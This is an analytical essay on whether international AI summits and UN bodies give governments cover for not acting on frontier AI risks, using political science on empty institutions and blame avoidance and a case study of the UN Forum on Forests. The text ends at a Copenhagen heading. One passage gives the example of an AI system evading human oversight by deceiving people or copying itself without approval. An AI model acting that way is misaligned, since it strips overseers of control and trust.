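# Do international AI bodies give governments cover for not acting on frontier risks?

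## What is claimed, and how it can be tested

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed in Seoul to work out the point at which the risks of the most capable AI systems become severe. They did not set that threshold in Seoul, but planned in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) to develop proposals in time for the next summit, in Paris.

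That is a deferral, because governments passed an unresolved risk to a later meeting instead of making a decision. The Seoul summit was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the United Nations has since added a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. Some people suspect that such meetings give governments cover, meaning that a government can protect itself from blame by pointing to a forum's work. Others see the meetings as the slow start of international rules, and some think they make little difference.

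### Frontier risks and the forums that discuss them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier risk means severe harm that these systems could cause or enable, such as large cyberattacks. The Seoul ministers described two other examples. A system might give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without approval.

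A forum here is any standing or recurring meeting of governments on a subject, whether or not it can make rules. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, can add legally binding protocols, and existing ones cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. AI summits instead end with declarations, which governments can ignore without breaking any law. In New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The safety pledges that the Indian government announced there were also voluntary (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

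Binding agreements are weaker than they may seem, though. Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist who has attended UN environmental negotiations since 1999, explained in an interview with Andrée and Katz-Rosene (2021), in *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics*, that treaties very rarely punish a state for breaking them. Most states comply with environmental treaties anyway, which he calls a puzzle. Part of the reason may be that negotiators can write rules so that even the worst polluters comply without changing much, as Bernauer points out in *The effect of international environmental institutions* (1995).

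A forum can also have the power to make binding rules but be unable to use it. The weapons convention decides by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision. In November 2026 its members met to decide what to do about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving the strike (only some use AI). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, based on Reuters reporting, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The conference gave a group of experts two more years to develop an instrument and, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), left them to recommend whether it should be binding.

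### Three claims inside one charge

The charge that a forum gives governments cover for not acting contains three claims, and people often run them together:

1. The forum is weak. It cannot make rules, or it has made none that change what governments and companies do.
2. Governments made it weak on purpose, because they wanted a body that would not constrain them.
3. The forum's existence reduces action elsewhere. Some government would have acted had the forum not existed, and did not. The short name for this is displacement.

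Evidence that international AI bodies are weak is easy to find. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, reviews the bodies governments have turned to, including the UN, the OECD and the G20, and concludes that none has delivered substantial progress on global AI governance. It attributes part of the failure to the bodies themselves: most have no enforcement powers, the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and the UN's search for consensus can weaken a text until everyone will accept it. It also identifies obstacles outside the bodies: the United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry through an international agreement, China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), and private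 companies hold most of the technical knowledge. If this account is right, the bodies fail to get governments to act but do not displace action, since governments would have made about as little progress had no summit ever been held.

Proof of bad intent would not be enough to show displacement either. A critic has to find a government that would have regulated without the forum. Suppose that states opposed to any limit on some technology set up a forum with no power to decide. Their intent is clear, but if none of them would have regulated anyway, the forum has not displaced any rules of theirs.

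Displacement can happen without bad intent. A minister who expects an international standard in two years has a decent reason to hold back a national bill, since parliament might otherwise have to write the law twice. A promising forum may even displace more national action than a hopeless one, because governments have little reason to wait for a body they expect nothing from. A critic who looks only for cynical motives may therefore miss the forums that displace the most.

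Whether the claim is true depends on the actions of a handful of governments, those with frontier developers on their territory or with a market that the developers cannot easily give up. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the companies behind frontier AI are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, and that developing nations largely lack frontier capabilities. Most of the 86 signatories in New Delhi could have done little alone to constrain a frontier developer, so the summit had little action to displace.

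### Four readings

Dimitrov gives the plainest statement of the view that forums provide cover. When states create a grand body with no power, he told Andrée and Katz-Rosene, they then use it as an excuse to say "We don't need anything else." In his account, the body reduces political pressure for real policy and makes collective inaction look legitimate. He calls such a body an empty institution, a concept with its own theory, and his examples are the UN Forum on Forests and the Copenhagen climate accord. Dimitrov was talking about pressure for international policy, so the claim that an AI forum also holds back national laws needs separate evidence.

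Officials who run these processes tend to describe them as first steps towards rules. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, its press release on the Seoul summit, presented the plan for risk thresholds as "an important first step" in a wider push for global standards. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the weapons decision of November 2026 a significant achievement and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. People who hold this view can point to framework conventions, treaties that set aims and procedures and leave binding limits to later protocols. They can also draw on Wilkinson and colleagues, whose study of government responses to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that rule-making after a crisis goes best when institutions and expertise already exist. A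 forum that achieves nothing in quiet years might therefore still be useful after a crisis.

A third view is that an international forum is the only sensible place to address such a risk. If one country restrains its developers and its neighbours do not, a pathogen or a cyberattack can still reach it from abroad. Dimitrov argues more generally that interdependence makes treaties necessary, and that they become less necessary, and perhaps less effective, when a problem crosses borders less. Those who hold this view often want more from the forum. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the weapons outcome a missed opportunity and urged states to answer a call by 163 of them to negotiate an instrument.

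This argument is only partly convincing for frontier AI. The AI Seoul Summit statement that affirms the need for international approaches also recognises the ministers' role in setting up frameworks for managing the risks "in our respective jurisdictions", and in promoting outside evaluation of models developed there. The signatories therefore did not think they had to wait for a common rule before acting. Dimitrov adds that states sometimes hold international talks on matters that do not strictly require them.

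The remaining view is that forums hardly matter either way. Bernauer describes this as the view of realists, a school of international relations scholars who hold that the design and effect of institutions reflect who has power and what they want. Powerful states ignore or change rules they dislike. If a forum and an outcome seem to go together, power and interests produced both. Wilkinson and colleagues come close to this view when they write about AI at present, since they think better-designed summits cannot resolve the conflict of interests at the frontier. But they disagree with the realists about what happens after a crisis.

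All sides can accept that a forum has met for ten years without producing a binding rule, but they disagree about what governments would have done without it. If the forum gives cover, governments would have done more. If it is a first step, they might have done as much in the short run but would have reached common rules later or never. Those who think only a forum can deal with the risk will say that governments might have acted alone but achieved little. Realists expect governments would have done the same without the forum.

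### The world without the forum

Nobody can observe what would have happened without an institution. Bernauer found that most studies of environmental institutions ignored this difficulty and credited the institution with changes that followed its creation. One of his examples is Charlotte Ku's study of the law of the sea. Of the more than 130 ocean boundaries that counted as settled in 1989, she found that 60 to 65 per cent had been settled after it became clear that a UN conference would recognise coastal zones. She attributed this to the treaty. She may have been right, but growing sea traffic could have pushed states to settle their boundaries even without a conference. The same error can also make an effective agreement look useless, for example if it cuts pollution but an unregulated tributary brings in more.

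Critics of AI forums can make the same mistake about inaction. If a government joins a summit and then passes no law on frontier AI for two years, the summit may be the cause, but so may fear of losing investment, company lobbying, or lack of interest.

Bernauer proposes measuring how far behaviour moves towards an institution's own goals, and then how much of that movement the institution caused, other things being equal. The first step works badly for these forums, because a forum whose stated goal is dialogue achieves it by meeting. The more useful baseline is the one Jørgen Wettestad and Steinar Andresen proposed for environmental agreements, which is what would have happened without the institution. Bernauer fairly objects that this baseline brings "more or less informed speculation" into the measurement. Any test for displacement has to rely on such speculation, so the aim has to be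 to make it better informed.

If a government was preparing a bill before a forum met, then dropped it afterwards and cited the forum, that is fairly strong evidence that the forum gave it cover. Comparing governments inside and outside a forum is less helpful. For example, the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025 (Krishnamurthy, 2025, *AI Action Summit*), but whatever led them to refuse could also explain how they treated AI companies afterwards.

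An institution can make a problem worse. Bernauer takes an example from Marc Levy, who also studies environmental institutions. The International Whaling Commission set a global quota for whales but no national ones, so each country built up a large fleet to catch as much as it could before the others did. That harm came from countries racing each other, whereas displacement would come from governments waiting to act, so the case does not show that displacement happens.

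A consensus decision also doesn't show why each state agreed to it, because states that want opposite things accept the same text. In Geneva in November 2026, a country could have accepted the two-year extension because it wanted a treaty and this was the best on offer, or because it wanted no treaty and this was the least bad option.

Stated reasons are not much more reliable. Dimitrov recalls a 2007 negotiation over a report by the UN's climate science panel, in which Saudi Arabia objected to a world map of future water supply. Its delegates said the map did not match what scientists had told them about their own region. Talks on the map lasted a day and a half, and it never appeared. Dimitrov, who was in the room, believes the delegates did not really dispute the science, but that is one participant's judgement of what others were thinking.

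### Five questions for every case

We can't observe governments' motives or what would have happened without the forum, so we must judge each case on evidence that can be checked. We ask the same five questions about each one.

1. Who proposed the body? If the states most opposed to rules did, that supports the claim that governments made it weak on purpose. If the states that wanted rules proposed it and then lost ground in the bargaining, its weakness looks more like the price of getting everyone to the table.
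2. What does its mandate allow? The mandate is the text that says what a body may do, and by when. A body that may only exchange views differs from one that may draft an instrument, and a date makes it possible to say later that a promise has failed. The Seoul ministers gave themselves one, the Paris summit. Krishnamurthy reported that discussions of AI risks took a back seat there.
3. Who could block it? The formal rule does not always settle this. Saudi Arabia kept a map out of a report by itself, while in 2010 Bolivia objected to a set of climate agreements in Cancún and the other countries adopted them anyway.
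4. Did governments cite the forum as a reason not to act? This is the most direct evidence of cover, and its absence counts for something, because governments often give other reasons. When France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's requirements for the most general AI models, they cited competitiveness, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. Even a clear citation falls short of displacement, since a government that never meant to act can also use a handy excuse.
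5. What followed? Binding rules may have come, or national laws, or only another mandate. It matters how long they took, because anyone can defend a forum without results by saying that it needs more time. It also matters where the rules came from. A treaty that states reached by leaving the forum and negotiating somewhere else is poor evidence that the forum was a first step.

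## Why a government might prefer an international body to acting alone

A government that could regulate frontier AI at home may have good reasons to go to an international body first, and may also have reasons it would rather not state.

### Reasons a minister could give in public

Suppose a country makes its developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The country bears the burden of the rule, but if the tests prevent a large cyberattack, computers abroad are safer too. Every government would rather have others take on this burden, so each may do less than it would like them all to do. The standard remedy for this collective-action problem is an agreement under which each government regulates on condition that the others do.

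Developers can also move abroad, or threaten to, if a country regulates alone. If they leave, the country loses jobs and tax revenue but still faces the risk from their models. A company can escape a rule about how it trains models by training them elsewhere, but it can escape a rule about what it sells only by giving up that market. Relocation is therefore a better reason to wait for a small country with one laboratory than for the United States or the EU, whose large markets companies want to keep.

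Governments may also want to share expertise. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and a common testing programme would save governments from competing for them. It would also save developers from putting their models through a dozen incompatible tests.

An international body can also make restrictions seem more legitimate. A country that restricts foreign AI systems alone may look as if it is protecting its own companies, and a common rule is less open to that suspicion. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, describe such organisations as representatives of a community of states, through which members can put common values into practice and enforce commitments. They identify two properties that make these organisations useful, centralisation and independence. A central staff can do work that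 many governments would otherwise duplicate, and its independence lets it do some of that work without each government's permission.

These are arguments for a fairly strong body. A summit that moves to a new host each time has little centralisation and hardly any independence, so the arguments don't explain why governments would choose that kind of summit.

*Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2014) argues that states turn to bodies with no founding treaty, such as the G7, when they need more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. States can use such a body to settle on a common approach at low risk, then carry it out themselves or hand it to a formal organisation. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) similarly argues that states, companies and activists often prefer less precise or less binding arrangements.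 Ministers can agree in two days that some AI risks are severe, but they might need years to agree on a legal definition, and the technology would have changed by then.

Weaker enforcement, though, helps a state that wants to do nothing just as much as one that wants to experiment.

Roger (2016) argues in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* that the usual explanations for why states choose informal bodies rest on weak evidence and leave out power and domestic politics. In his account, states often choose these bodies because they let officials in powerful states keep control over their own international work and let politicians get round domestic opponents of their foreign policies. He supports this with a statistical analysis of formal and informal organisations created from 1950 onwards. If he is right, a weak body can suit particular people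 inside a government even when their country would gain from binding rules.

### Avoiding blame

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that many politicians care more about avoiding blame than about getting credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. These politicians therefore keep awkward matters off the agenda, look for scapegoats or leave difficult decisions to others.

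On this account, ministers risk blame whether or not they regulate frontier AI. Developers and their investors notice at once when a strict rule hurts them, while the people it protects may never know they were protected. If the government doesn't act, few people are visibly harmed until something goes wrong, when a great many may be. An international forum appeals to a minister who fears both kinds of blame, because attending it shows concern without burdening industry.

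An international body can protect a government from blame in two ways. The government can make the body a scapegoat for a policy that went badly, or use it as a smokescreen, spreading responsibility so widely that nobody can say who failed. *No place to hide* (Zangl, Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues, 2024) cites Christopher Hood's work on blame in government for the scapegoat idea and Dimitrov's work on empty institutions for the smokescreen. *How European integration affects blame games in national politics* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Kriegmair and Rittberger, 2020) points out that governments in the EU can blame its institutions, other member states or their own predecessors.

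Some evidence suggests that delegation protects governments from blame. *Blame Shifting and Blame Obfuscation* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues, 2023) examined media coverage of two disputed EU policies, one from the financial crisis and one from the migration crisis. Governments received a smaller share of the blame when the body in charge was independent of their control, and there was less blame overall when that body was outside the government apparatus. An AI summit is outside any one government but is hardly independent of governments, so if the findings carry over, a summit should be better at reducing overall criticism than at shifting it away from governments.

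Governments seem to find it harder to escape blame for failing to act. Zangl and colleagues collected 574 statements of blame about four EU failures from eight newspapers in Germany, France, Austria and the United Kingdom. When the EU could not agree on a substantial intervention in Libya in 2011, 57 of 100 statements blamed individual member states, with Germany a frequent target. When national climate plans fell short of the EU's goals, 53 per cent of statements blamed individual states. When the EU agreed on a policy that disappointed, most statements blamed the EU or its members as a group. This was true of 69 per cent of 197 statements about the 2014 sanctions against Russia, which critics found too soft or too expensive, and 86 per cent of statements about the EU's emissions trading scheme.

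Zangl and colleagues explain that when a body adopts a poor policy, outsiders struggle to work out who pushed for it, but when one country blocks a decision, the countries that wanted it have good reason to name that country.

This is a serious problem for the claim that forums give easy cover, although the majorities against individual states were slim and the British newspapers showed no clear difference between the types of failure. The study also covers an organisation that had the power to act and that the public expected to act, whereas some forums have mandates that exclude making rules. No member can propose a rule in such a forum, so no member has to be seen blocking one. If Zangl and colleagues are right about why states that block action get blamed, this kind of forum should protect its members better than one that tries to make a rule and fails.

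Governments do not always want to blame an international body. Heinkelmann-Wild, Hunter and Shim (2025), in *Perfect Scapegoats?*, collected more than 800 statements about the International Monetary Fund by heads of government in major borrowing countries. The leaders often blamed the Fund, but they defended it more often. This is a problem for the idea that governments use international bodies as scapegoats, but much less of a problem for the idea that they use them as cover, because a minister who wants cover has to say that the forum is doing useful work.

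A closer parallel may be the public inquiry, which a minister appoints after a scandal or disaster. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) lists the advantages that scholars have claimed an inquiry gives the minister. It takes the matter out of politics and gives time for anger to fade or an election to pass. It also suggests that the minister is not among the suspects, and it can block rival investigations.

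Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested whether just appointing an inquiry lowers the responsibility that people assign to a minister. He gave 237 British participants a story about a dangerous arthritis drug that regulators had approved. One group also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate. The results did not support the idea that news of the appointment protects the minister. But the experiment measured opinions about responsibility, so it could not show whether an inquiry gives a government more time or keeps rivals away. Those benefits may matter more to a government that sends a risk to an international panel.

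### Talk that stands in for action

A government can also put off action without anyone planning to dodge blame. Brunsson's *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986) uses studies of Swedish local governments to describe what organisations do when they can't meet all the demands on them. They can satisfy one group with what they say, another with what they decide and a third with what they do. Scholars call this organised hypocrisy.

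One Swedish city could afford at most one of the large investments its voters wanted. Before an election, leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a new school first, and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked the school next to last. The budget that followed included four other projects, and the city built one of them, a new town hall.

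Sincere people can produce this kind of hypocrisy. Brunsson notes that it arises easily when departments work independently of each other. A foreign ministry might sincerely sign a declaration on severe AI risks while the industry ministry offers cheap land and electricity to the developers whose systems raise those risks.

Brunsson also thinks that unsolvable problems are especially attractive to such organisations, because nobody can demand a solution and the discussion never has to end. A forum could spend decades discussing some questions about frontier AI, such as how to guarantee that people will keep control of a very capable system, which nobody knows how to do. Governments do know how to make companies report accidents, so it would be a bad sign if a forum spent its time on guaranteeing control and never got to accident reporting.

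However, the Swedish case is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks. The city could afford only one project, so the talk did not deprive voters of the other 43. It may only have let politicians avoid saying so before the election. Brunsson also tentatively suggests that talk in one direction makes it easier to act in the other. His example is that the most extensive socialisation of Swedish industry took place under a liberal government, after 44 years of socialist rule. One example is weak evidence, but if he is right, grave speeches about AI risk could help a government loosen its rules, which would be worse than failing to tighten them.

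Some scholars of corporate social responsibility are more hopeful about hypocrisy. Christensen's *Timely hypocrisy* considers how hypocritical talk might have effects beyond the moment, and Morsing's *Talk action dynamics* treats talk and action as intertwined. A declaration could similarly affect what governments do later, if someone with influence quotes it back to the ministers who signed it.

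### The people who need the meeting to succeed

The permanent staff of an international forum, its secretariat, have their own interests. Zangl and colleagues expect such staff to take blame quietly instead of reminding the public which governments approved a failed policy, because member states gave the organisation its authority and can usually take it back. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl, in *No Defenseless Scapegoats! Blame Avoidance Strategies of International Organizations*, describe staff who are less timid and in some cases obscure their own responsibility or even attack the member states. Either way, the staff have little to gain from announcing that their meetings achieve nothing. Brunsson remarks that "Problems often live longer than solutions", and an organisation set up to discuss a problem can last as long as the problem does.

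Host governments spend money and prestige on a summit and want a signed text at the end. The easiest way to get more signatures is to ask for less, so a host that judges success by the number of signatures will be tempted to accept a weaker declaration. Diplomats who have negotiated for two weeks have a similar reason to avoid leaving without an agreement, and the Copenhagen climate summit is a likely example.

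A minister who sincerely prefers a common rule has to guess how likely one is, and can be misled because much of the information comes from people who need the process to look like it is working.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these motives can keep a government from acting when it otherwise would have. It also shows how they can produce the same visible behaviour in a government that would not have acted anyway.

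Suppose a country would lose 10 from a domestic rule on frontier AI and gain 4 from reduced risk, for a net loss of 6. If the government openly did nothing, it would lose 8 from blame. Without an international forum, the government adopts the rule because that is the smaller loss. With a forum, it can take part and defer the rule. It loses 1 by taking part, but the blame halves to 4, for a total loss of 5, so the government defers a rule it would otherwise have adopted.

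If inaction would bring blame of only 3, the government would not adopt the rule even without the forum. It still joins the forum, because joining takes away 1 but cuts the blame to 1.5, which leaves the government at −2.5 instead of −3.

| Choice | Blame for inaction is 8 | Blame for inaction is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | −6 | −6 |
| Openly do nothing | −8 | −3 |
| Join the forum and wait | −5 | −2.5 |

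An observer would see two governments attend the same meeting and pass no law, but only the one that faced blame of 8 would have acted without the forum.

With these costs, the forum displaces action when the blame for inaction is between 6 and 10. Below 6, the government would not have acted even without the forum. Above 10, it regulates despite the forum, because half the blame plus the cost of attending is more than 6. So displacement happens under moderate pressure at home, when voters care enough that the government would regulate if there were no forum, but not enough to make it regulate when it can attend one instead.

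The result also depends on how much blame the forum removes. When the blame is 8, the government defers only if the forum removes more than three eighths of it. If the forum removed only a quarter, deferral would be worth −7 and the government would regulate. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experiment gives reason to doubt that announcing a process removes enough blame.

So far the forum has offered the government only protection from blame. Suppose joint rules would also reduce its country's risk by 20, because five countries would adopt the rule and each country's rule would lower the risk in all five by 4. The government that faced blame of 8 would then give up a certain reduction of 4 for a chance of 20. Deferring lowers the expected reduction only if the chance of joint rules is below 4/20, or 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, the government still drops its domestic rule because of the forum, but the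 country can expect a reduction of 6 instead of 4. The government that faced blame of 3 had no rule to give up, so any chance of joint rules is a gain.

The same numbers show why joint rules are hard to get. If all five countries regulated, each would pay 10 for protection worth 20, a net gain of 10. A country that stayed out while the other four regulated would get 16 and pay nothing. Unless the agreement removes that advantage, each country is better off leaving regulation to the others, and the chance of joint rules may be well under 20 per cent.

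Of the many things the model leaves out, time is probably the most important, because AI changes so fast. If joint rules arrive halfway through the period that matters, their benefit falls from 20 to 10, and the threshold doubles to 40 per cent.

It also assumes that a government which acts alone gives up on joint rules, though other countries might copy its rule and it could still attend the forum. If acting alone left a 10 per cent chance of joint rules, the expected protection from acting alone would be 5.6, and deferral would need at least a 28 per cent chance of joint rules to match it.

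Adding the minister's blame and the public's reduced risk into one total is also questionable, because they affect different people. A minister who cares mostly about blame may defer even when the country would be better off with the rule.

Finally, in the model, a forum can reduce blame but never increase it. But a scientific panel that made voters take the risk seriously might raise the blame for inaction from 3 to 12. The government would then lose 7 by waiting in the forum, so it would adopt the rule.

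## Forests and the Copenhagen climate summit: bodies designed to decide nothing

The world has no binding treaty on deforestation. Governments spent the 1990s arguing over whether to negotiate one, and in 2000 they instead set up the UN Forum on Forests, a permanent body that cannot bind its members. Dimitrov watched much of the bargaining and developed his theory of empty institutions from it.

### What makes an institution empty

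In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics*, Dimitrov (2019) calls an international institution empty if its mandate leaves it unable to make policy or carry it out. Because this definition depends on what the rules allow, a treaty that states break is not empty, and neither is a body that tries to agree on limits and fails. The weapons convention is therefore not empty.

Dimitrov took part in 21 rounds of negotiations over ten years and interviewed 44 diplomats and policymakers from 24 countries. His cases are the UN Forum on Forests, the UN Commission on Sustainable Development and the Copenhagen Accord, the text that came out of the 2009 climate summit. He considers three reasons why governments might create something empty:

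1. They want to pre-empt policy. A body with no powers occupies the place where a real one might have gone, and critics find it harder to say that nothing exists. Dimitrov (2005), in *Hostage to Norms*, had already called such bodies "decoy" institutions.
2. They want to hide failure. Talks have collapsed, the public expects a result, and a new body looks like one.
3. They feel bound by a norm that any institution is better than none. Walking away from a global problem looks improper, so governments keep a failed process going even when they expect little from it.

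These explanations differ on who should have wanted the body. If governments wanted to pre-empt policy, the opponents of rules should have proposed it. If they wanted to hide failure, the supporters of rules should have wanted it too, since they had also failed. If they were following a norm, governments might have accepted a body that hardly any of them had asked for.

### Ten years of talks about a forest treaty

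At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed only on a statement of forest principles, whose official title begins with the words "Non-legally Binding". A UN panel took up the subject in 1995. It met four times and produced about 140 proposals for action, but its members could not agree on money, on trade, or on whether to start negotiating a treaty. In 1997 the UN General Assembly replaced the panel with another temporary body and asked it to work towards consensus on international arrangements, possibly including a treaty. That body held its last session in New York in early 2000, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 January* (2000) describes in detail. (The Bulletin is a reporting service that covers environmental negotiations.)

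Countries did not split along the usual lines of rich and poor. Canada, the EU, Switzerland, Russia and Senegal wanted a treaty. Brazil thought there was too little consensus or knowledge to begin, and New Zealand argued that negotiating one would get in the way of action. Some supporters hoped for new money or for protection of their timber trade, while some opponents worried about sovereignty. Groups outside government were also divided. Indigenous peoples feared that a treaty would intrude further on their rights, and some campaign groups feared that it would legitimise bad forestry.

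Dimitrov told Andrée and Katz-Rosene that the United States and Brazil formed the core of the coalition against a treaty. He said that when time was running out, the United States gave an impressive speech about the value of forests and proposed a permanent organisation for non-binding discussions, which everybody else opposed. If he is right, the proposal came from a government that opposed a treaty, as the pre-emption explanation predicts.

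According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 February 2000* (2000), the two co-chairs of the New York session, from Iran and Finland, proposed a text that would create a "UN Forest Council" and left out a treaty. The United States, Australia, and the G-77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, all accepted it as a basis for discussion. The bloc preferred an annual forum that worked on policy and did not build support for a treaty. African environment ministers had also said they would like a permanent forum. The United States may have had the idea first, or pushed it in private, but other governments gave it more support than Dimitrov recalls.

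Each camp then refused to accept the other's proposal unless its own was accepted too. Some treaty supporters refused any mention of a new forum unless the text also mentioned a treaty, and several of them said a forum would not bring action. Their opponents wanted the forum without the treaty.

The final plenary opened at midnight on Friday 11 February. By two in the morning the G-77 and China were objecting to the word "develop" in a passage about a legal framework, and a co-chair asked a few key delegates to settle the matter in private. They returned just before six with a compromise under which the UN would, within five years, consider "recommending the parameters of a mandate for developing a legal framework". This kept the word "develop", but before anyone could draft a treaty, governments would have to consider the question, recommend the outlines of a mandate and then agree on the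 mandate itself.

The Bulletin judged the wording obscure enough for both camps to feel they had won. Canada's delegate said he was proud to have achieved what his country had long wanted. Another delegate privately predicted that in five years many lawyers would be charging the public to work out what the negotiators had meant.

### A mandate that both sides weakened

The UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) adopted the deal as Resolution 2000/35 that October without a vote, according to ECOSOC's *Report on the 4th session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests* (2000). The new Forum was open to every state and would have a small secretariat. It would meet once a year for up to two weeks, with ministers attending for two or three days if needed.

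A note by FAO (2001), the UN's food and agriculture agency, quotes much of the resolution. It lists six functions for the Forum and the agencies working with it, none of which gives the Forum power to bind its members. They include carrying forward the proposals of the 1990s, coordinating organisations that deal with forests, and monitoring progress through reports by governments and international bodies.

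Dimitrov bases his reading of the mandate on one paragraph, which asks the Forum to look for ways to improve coordination, for instance by making its reports available to other UN bodies. The resolution also mentions "continued policy development", asks for ways to raise money, and repeats the five-year clause. So the mandate left a route to a treaty, although any country opposed to one would have several chances to block it.

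According to Dimitrov, supporters of a treaty helped strip the Forum of powers at its first working session in June 2001. He told Andrée and Katz-Rosene that governments negotiated its key documents word by word and together made sure it could not make forest policy, carry it out, or pay anyone else to do so.

Countries that wanted strong rules had a good reason for weakening the Forum. If it produced respectable voluntary policies, opponents could say that a treaty was unnecessary, but a forum that plainly did nothing would leave the case for a treaty intact. These countries seem to have taken seriously the danger that the Forum would give governments cover for not acting.

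This behaviour doesn't fit the idea that opponents of rules tricked everyone else. Pre-emption may explain what the United States and Brazil wanted, but not why treaty supporters agreed. They probably agreed partly because they feared visible failure. Gabon's delegate, who wanted a treaty, said he hoped the world would not "blame" the talks for "wasting time". The norm explanation also fits, since several treaty supporters accepted a body they expected little from.

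Intent is also harder to establish than Dimitrov suggests. The Bulletin keeps countries anonymous when it reports on closed meetings, so readers learn that "one developed country" objected but not which one. Dimitrov's account is valuable because he was there, but outsiders can't easily check what he says about who removed what.

A dispute about money could have produced much the same result without anyone intending to create a body that decides nothing. Some developing countries refused to consider a treaty without an explicit promise of new funds. Developed countries had little to offer, and delegates speculated informally that some of these countries were hiding this to avoid turning others against a treaty. If negotiators delete everything that somebody objects to, they may end up with a body that can only hold discussions, even though each of them wanted more.

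### After the five years

The Forum soon ran into trouble with the five-year clause. At its second session, delegates were supposed to write terms of reference for an expert group on the legal framework. According to IISD, the institute that publishes the Bulletin, they failed to agree and forwarded a draft that was entirely in brackets, which mark disputed text.

In 2000, governments promised to consider a mandate for a legal framework on forests. When the question fell due in May 2005, delegates agreed in principle to negotiate the terms of reference for a voluntary code "at some future date", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–27 May 2005* (2005). They sent the rest of their draft to the next session, in 2006.

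UN Web TV's *United Nations Forum on Forests (UNFF)* lists what the Forum has produced since then: a forest instrument in 2007, a network to help countries find finance in 2015, and a strategic plan with six global goals in 2017. The instrument is voluntary. On a strict reading of Dimitrov's definition, a body that can write an instrument and a strategic plan is not quite empty, though he could fairly reply that neither obliges anyone to act. In May 2026, according to ECOSOC's *Outcome of the twenty first session of the United Nations Forum on Forests* (2026), the Forum's members were still emphasising the need for "urgent actions" to carry out the plan.

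In March 2000 the Indian magazine Down To Earth reported that more than a hundred governments had agreed to set up the Forum, a permanent UN body "to protect forests". Dimitrov thinks this is the impression they wanted to give. But the same short report, *United Nations* (2000), also said that governments had stopped short of the full treaty talks Canada wanted. One press report can't settle whether the Forum misled the public, but it does show that the failure to agree on treaty talks was easy to find out about.

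### Did the Forum stop anyone from acting?

Governments probably could not have agreed on a global treaty. The United States, Brazil and most developing countries had opposed one for years before the Forum existed, so the Forum can't have caused their opposition.

A smaller treaty among the countries that wanted one is more likely to have been displaced. Canada and the EU might have gone ahead without the opponents if the five-year clause had not given them a reason to wait. But when European governments later tried to negotiate a forest treaty for their own region, the talks opened in 2011 and stopped in 2013 without an agreed text. The United States and Brazil were not there to block them, which suggests that the supporters' own disagreements were a large part of the problem.

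Governments also acted alone while the Forum was meeting. In 2004 Brazil began a national plan against deforestation in the Amazon, and by 2012 the area cleared each year had fallen by more than 80 per cent. The United States banned trade in illegally logged wood in 2008, and the EU adopted its own rules on illegal timber in 2010. Governments also moved much of their work on tropical forests into the UN climate talks.

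The EU went furthest in 2023, with a regulation that bans beef, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood from its market if they come from land deforested after 2020. Companies were due to comply from the end of 2024. The EU postponed the date by a year, and in December 2025 postponed it again, to the end of 2026 for larger companies. The European Commission said first that companies and trading partners needed more time to prepare, and later that its computer system might not cope. It did not justify the delays by arguing that the UN Forum was already dealing with deforestation.

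This is fairly strong evidence that the Forum did not prevent action outside it. The Forum may still have delayed some of these measures, since eight years passed between its creation and the American ban. National laws also can't refute Dimitrov's claim, which is about international policy. But he gave Andrée and Katz-Rosene no example of a government citing the Forum as a reason to reject a forest measure.

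### The Commission on Sustainable Development

The UN created the Commission on Sustainable Development after the Rio summit to follow up on governments' promises there. It could review and recommend, and both forest bodies of the 1990s reported to it. When the forest panel sent it recommendations in 1997, the Commission could not take them further, and governments needed a special session of the General Assembly to reach agreement. One delegate in New York thought a body under the Commission was unlikely to have enough authority to deal with the World Bank or the World Trade Organization, whose decisions affect forests far more.

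After the forest talks ended with a plan for another forum, Canada's delegate called them the Commission's most significant accomplishment. In 2013 the UN replaced the Commission with a new body for discussion, the High-level Political Forum on Sustainable Development. This fits the norm explanation well, because governments set up another institution after the first had disappointed them.

### Copenhagen, 2009

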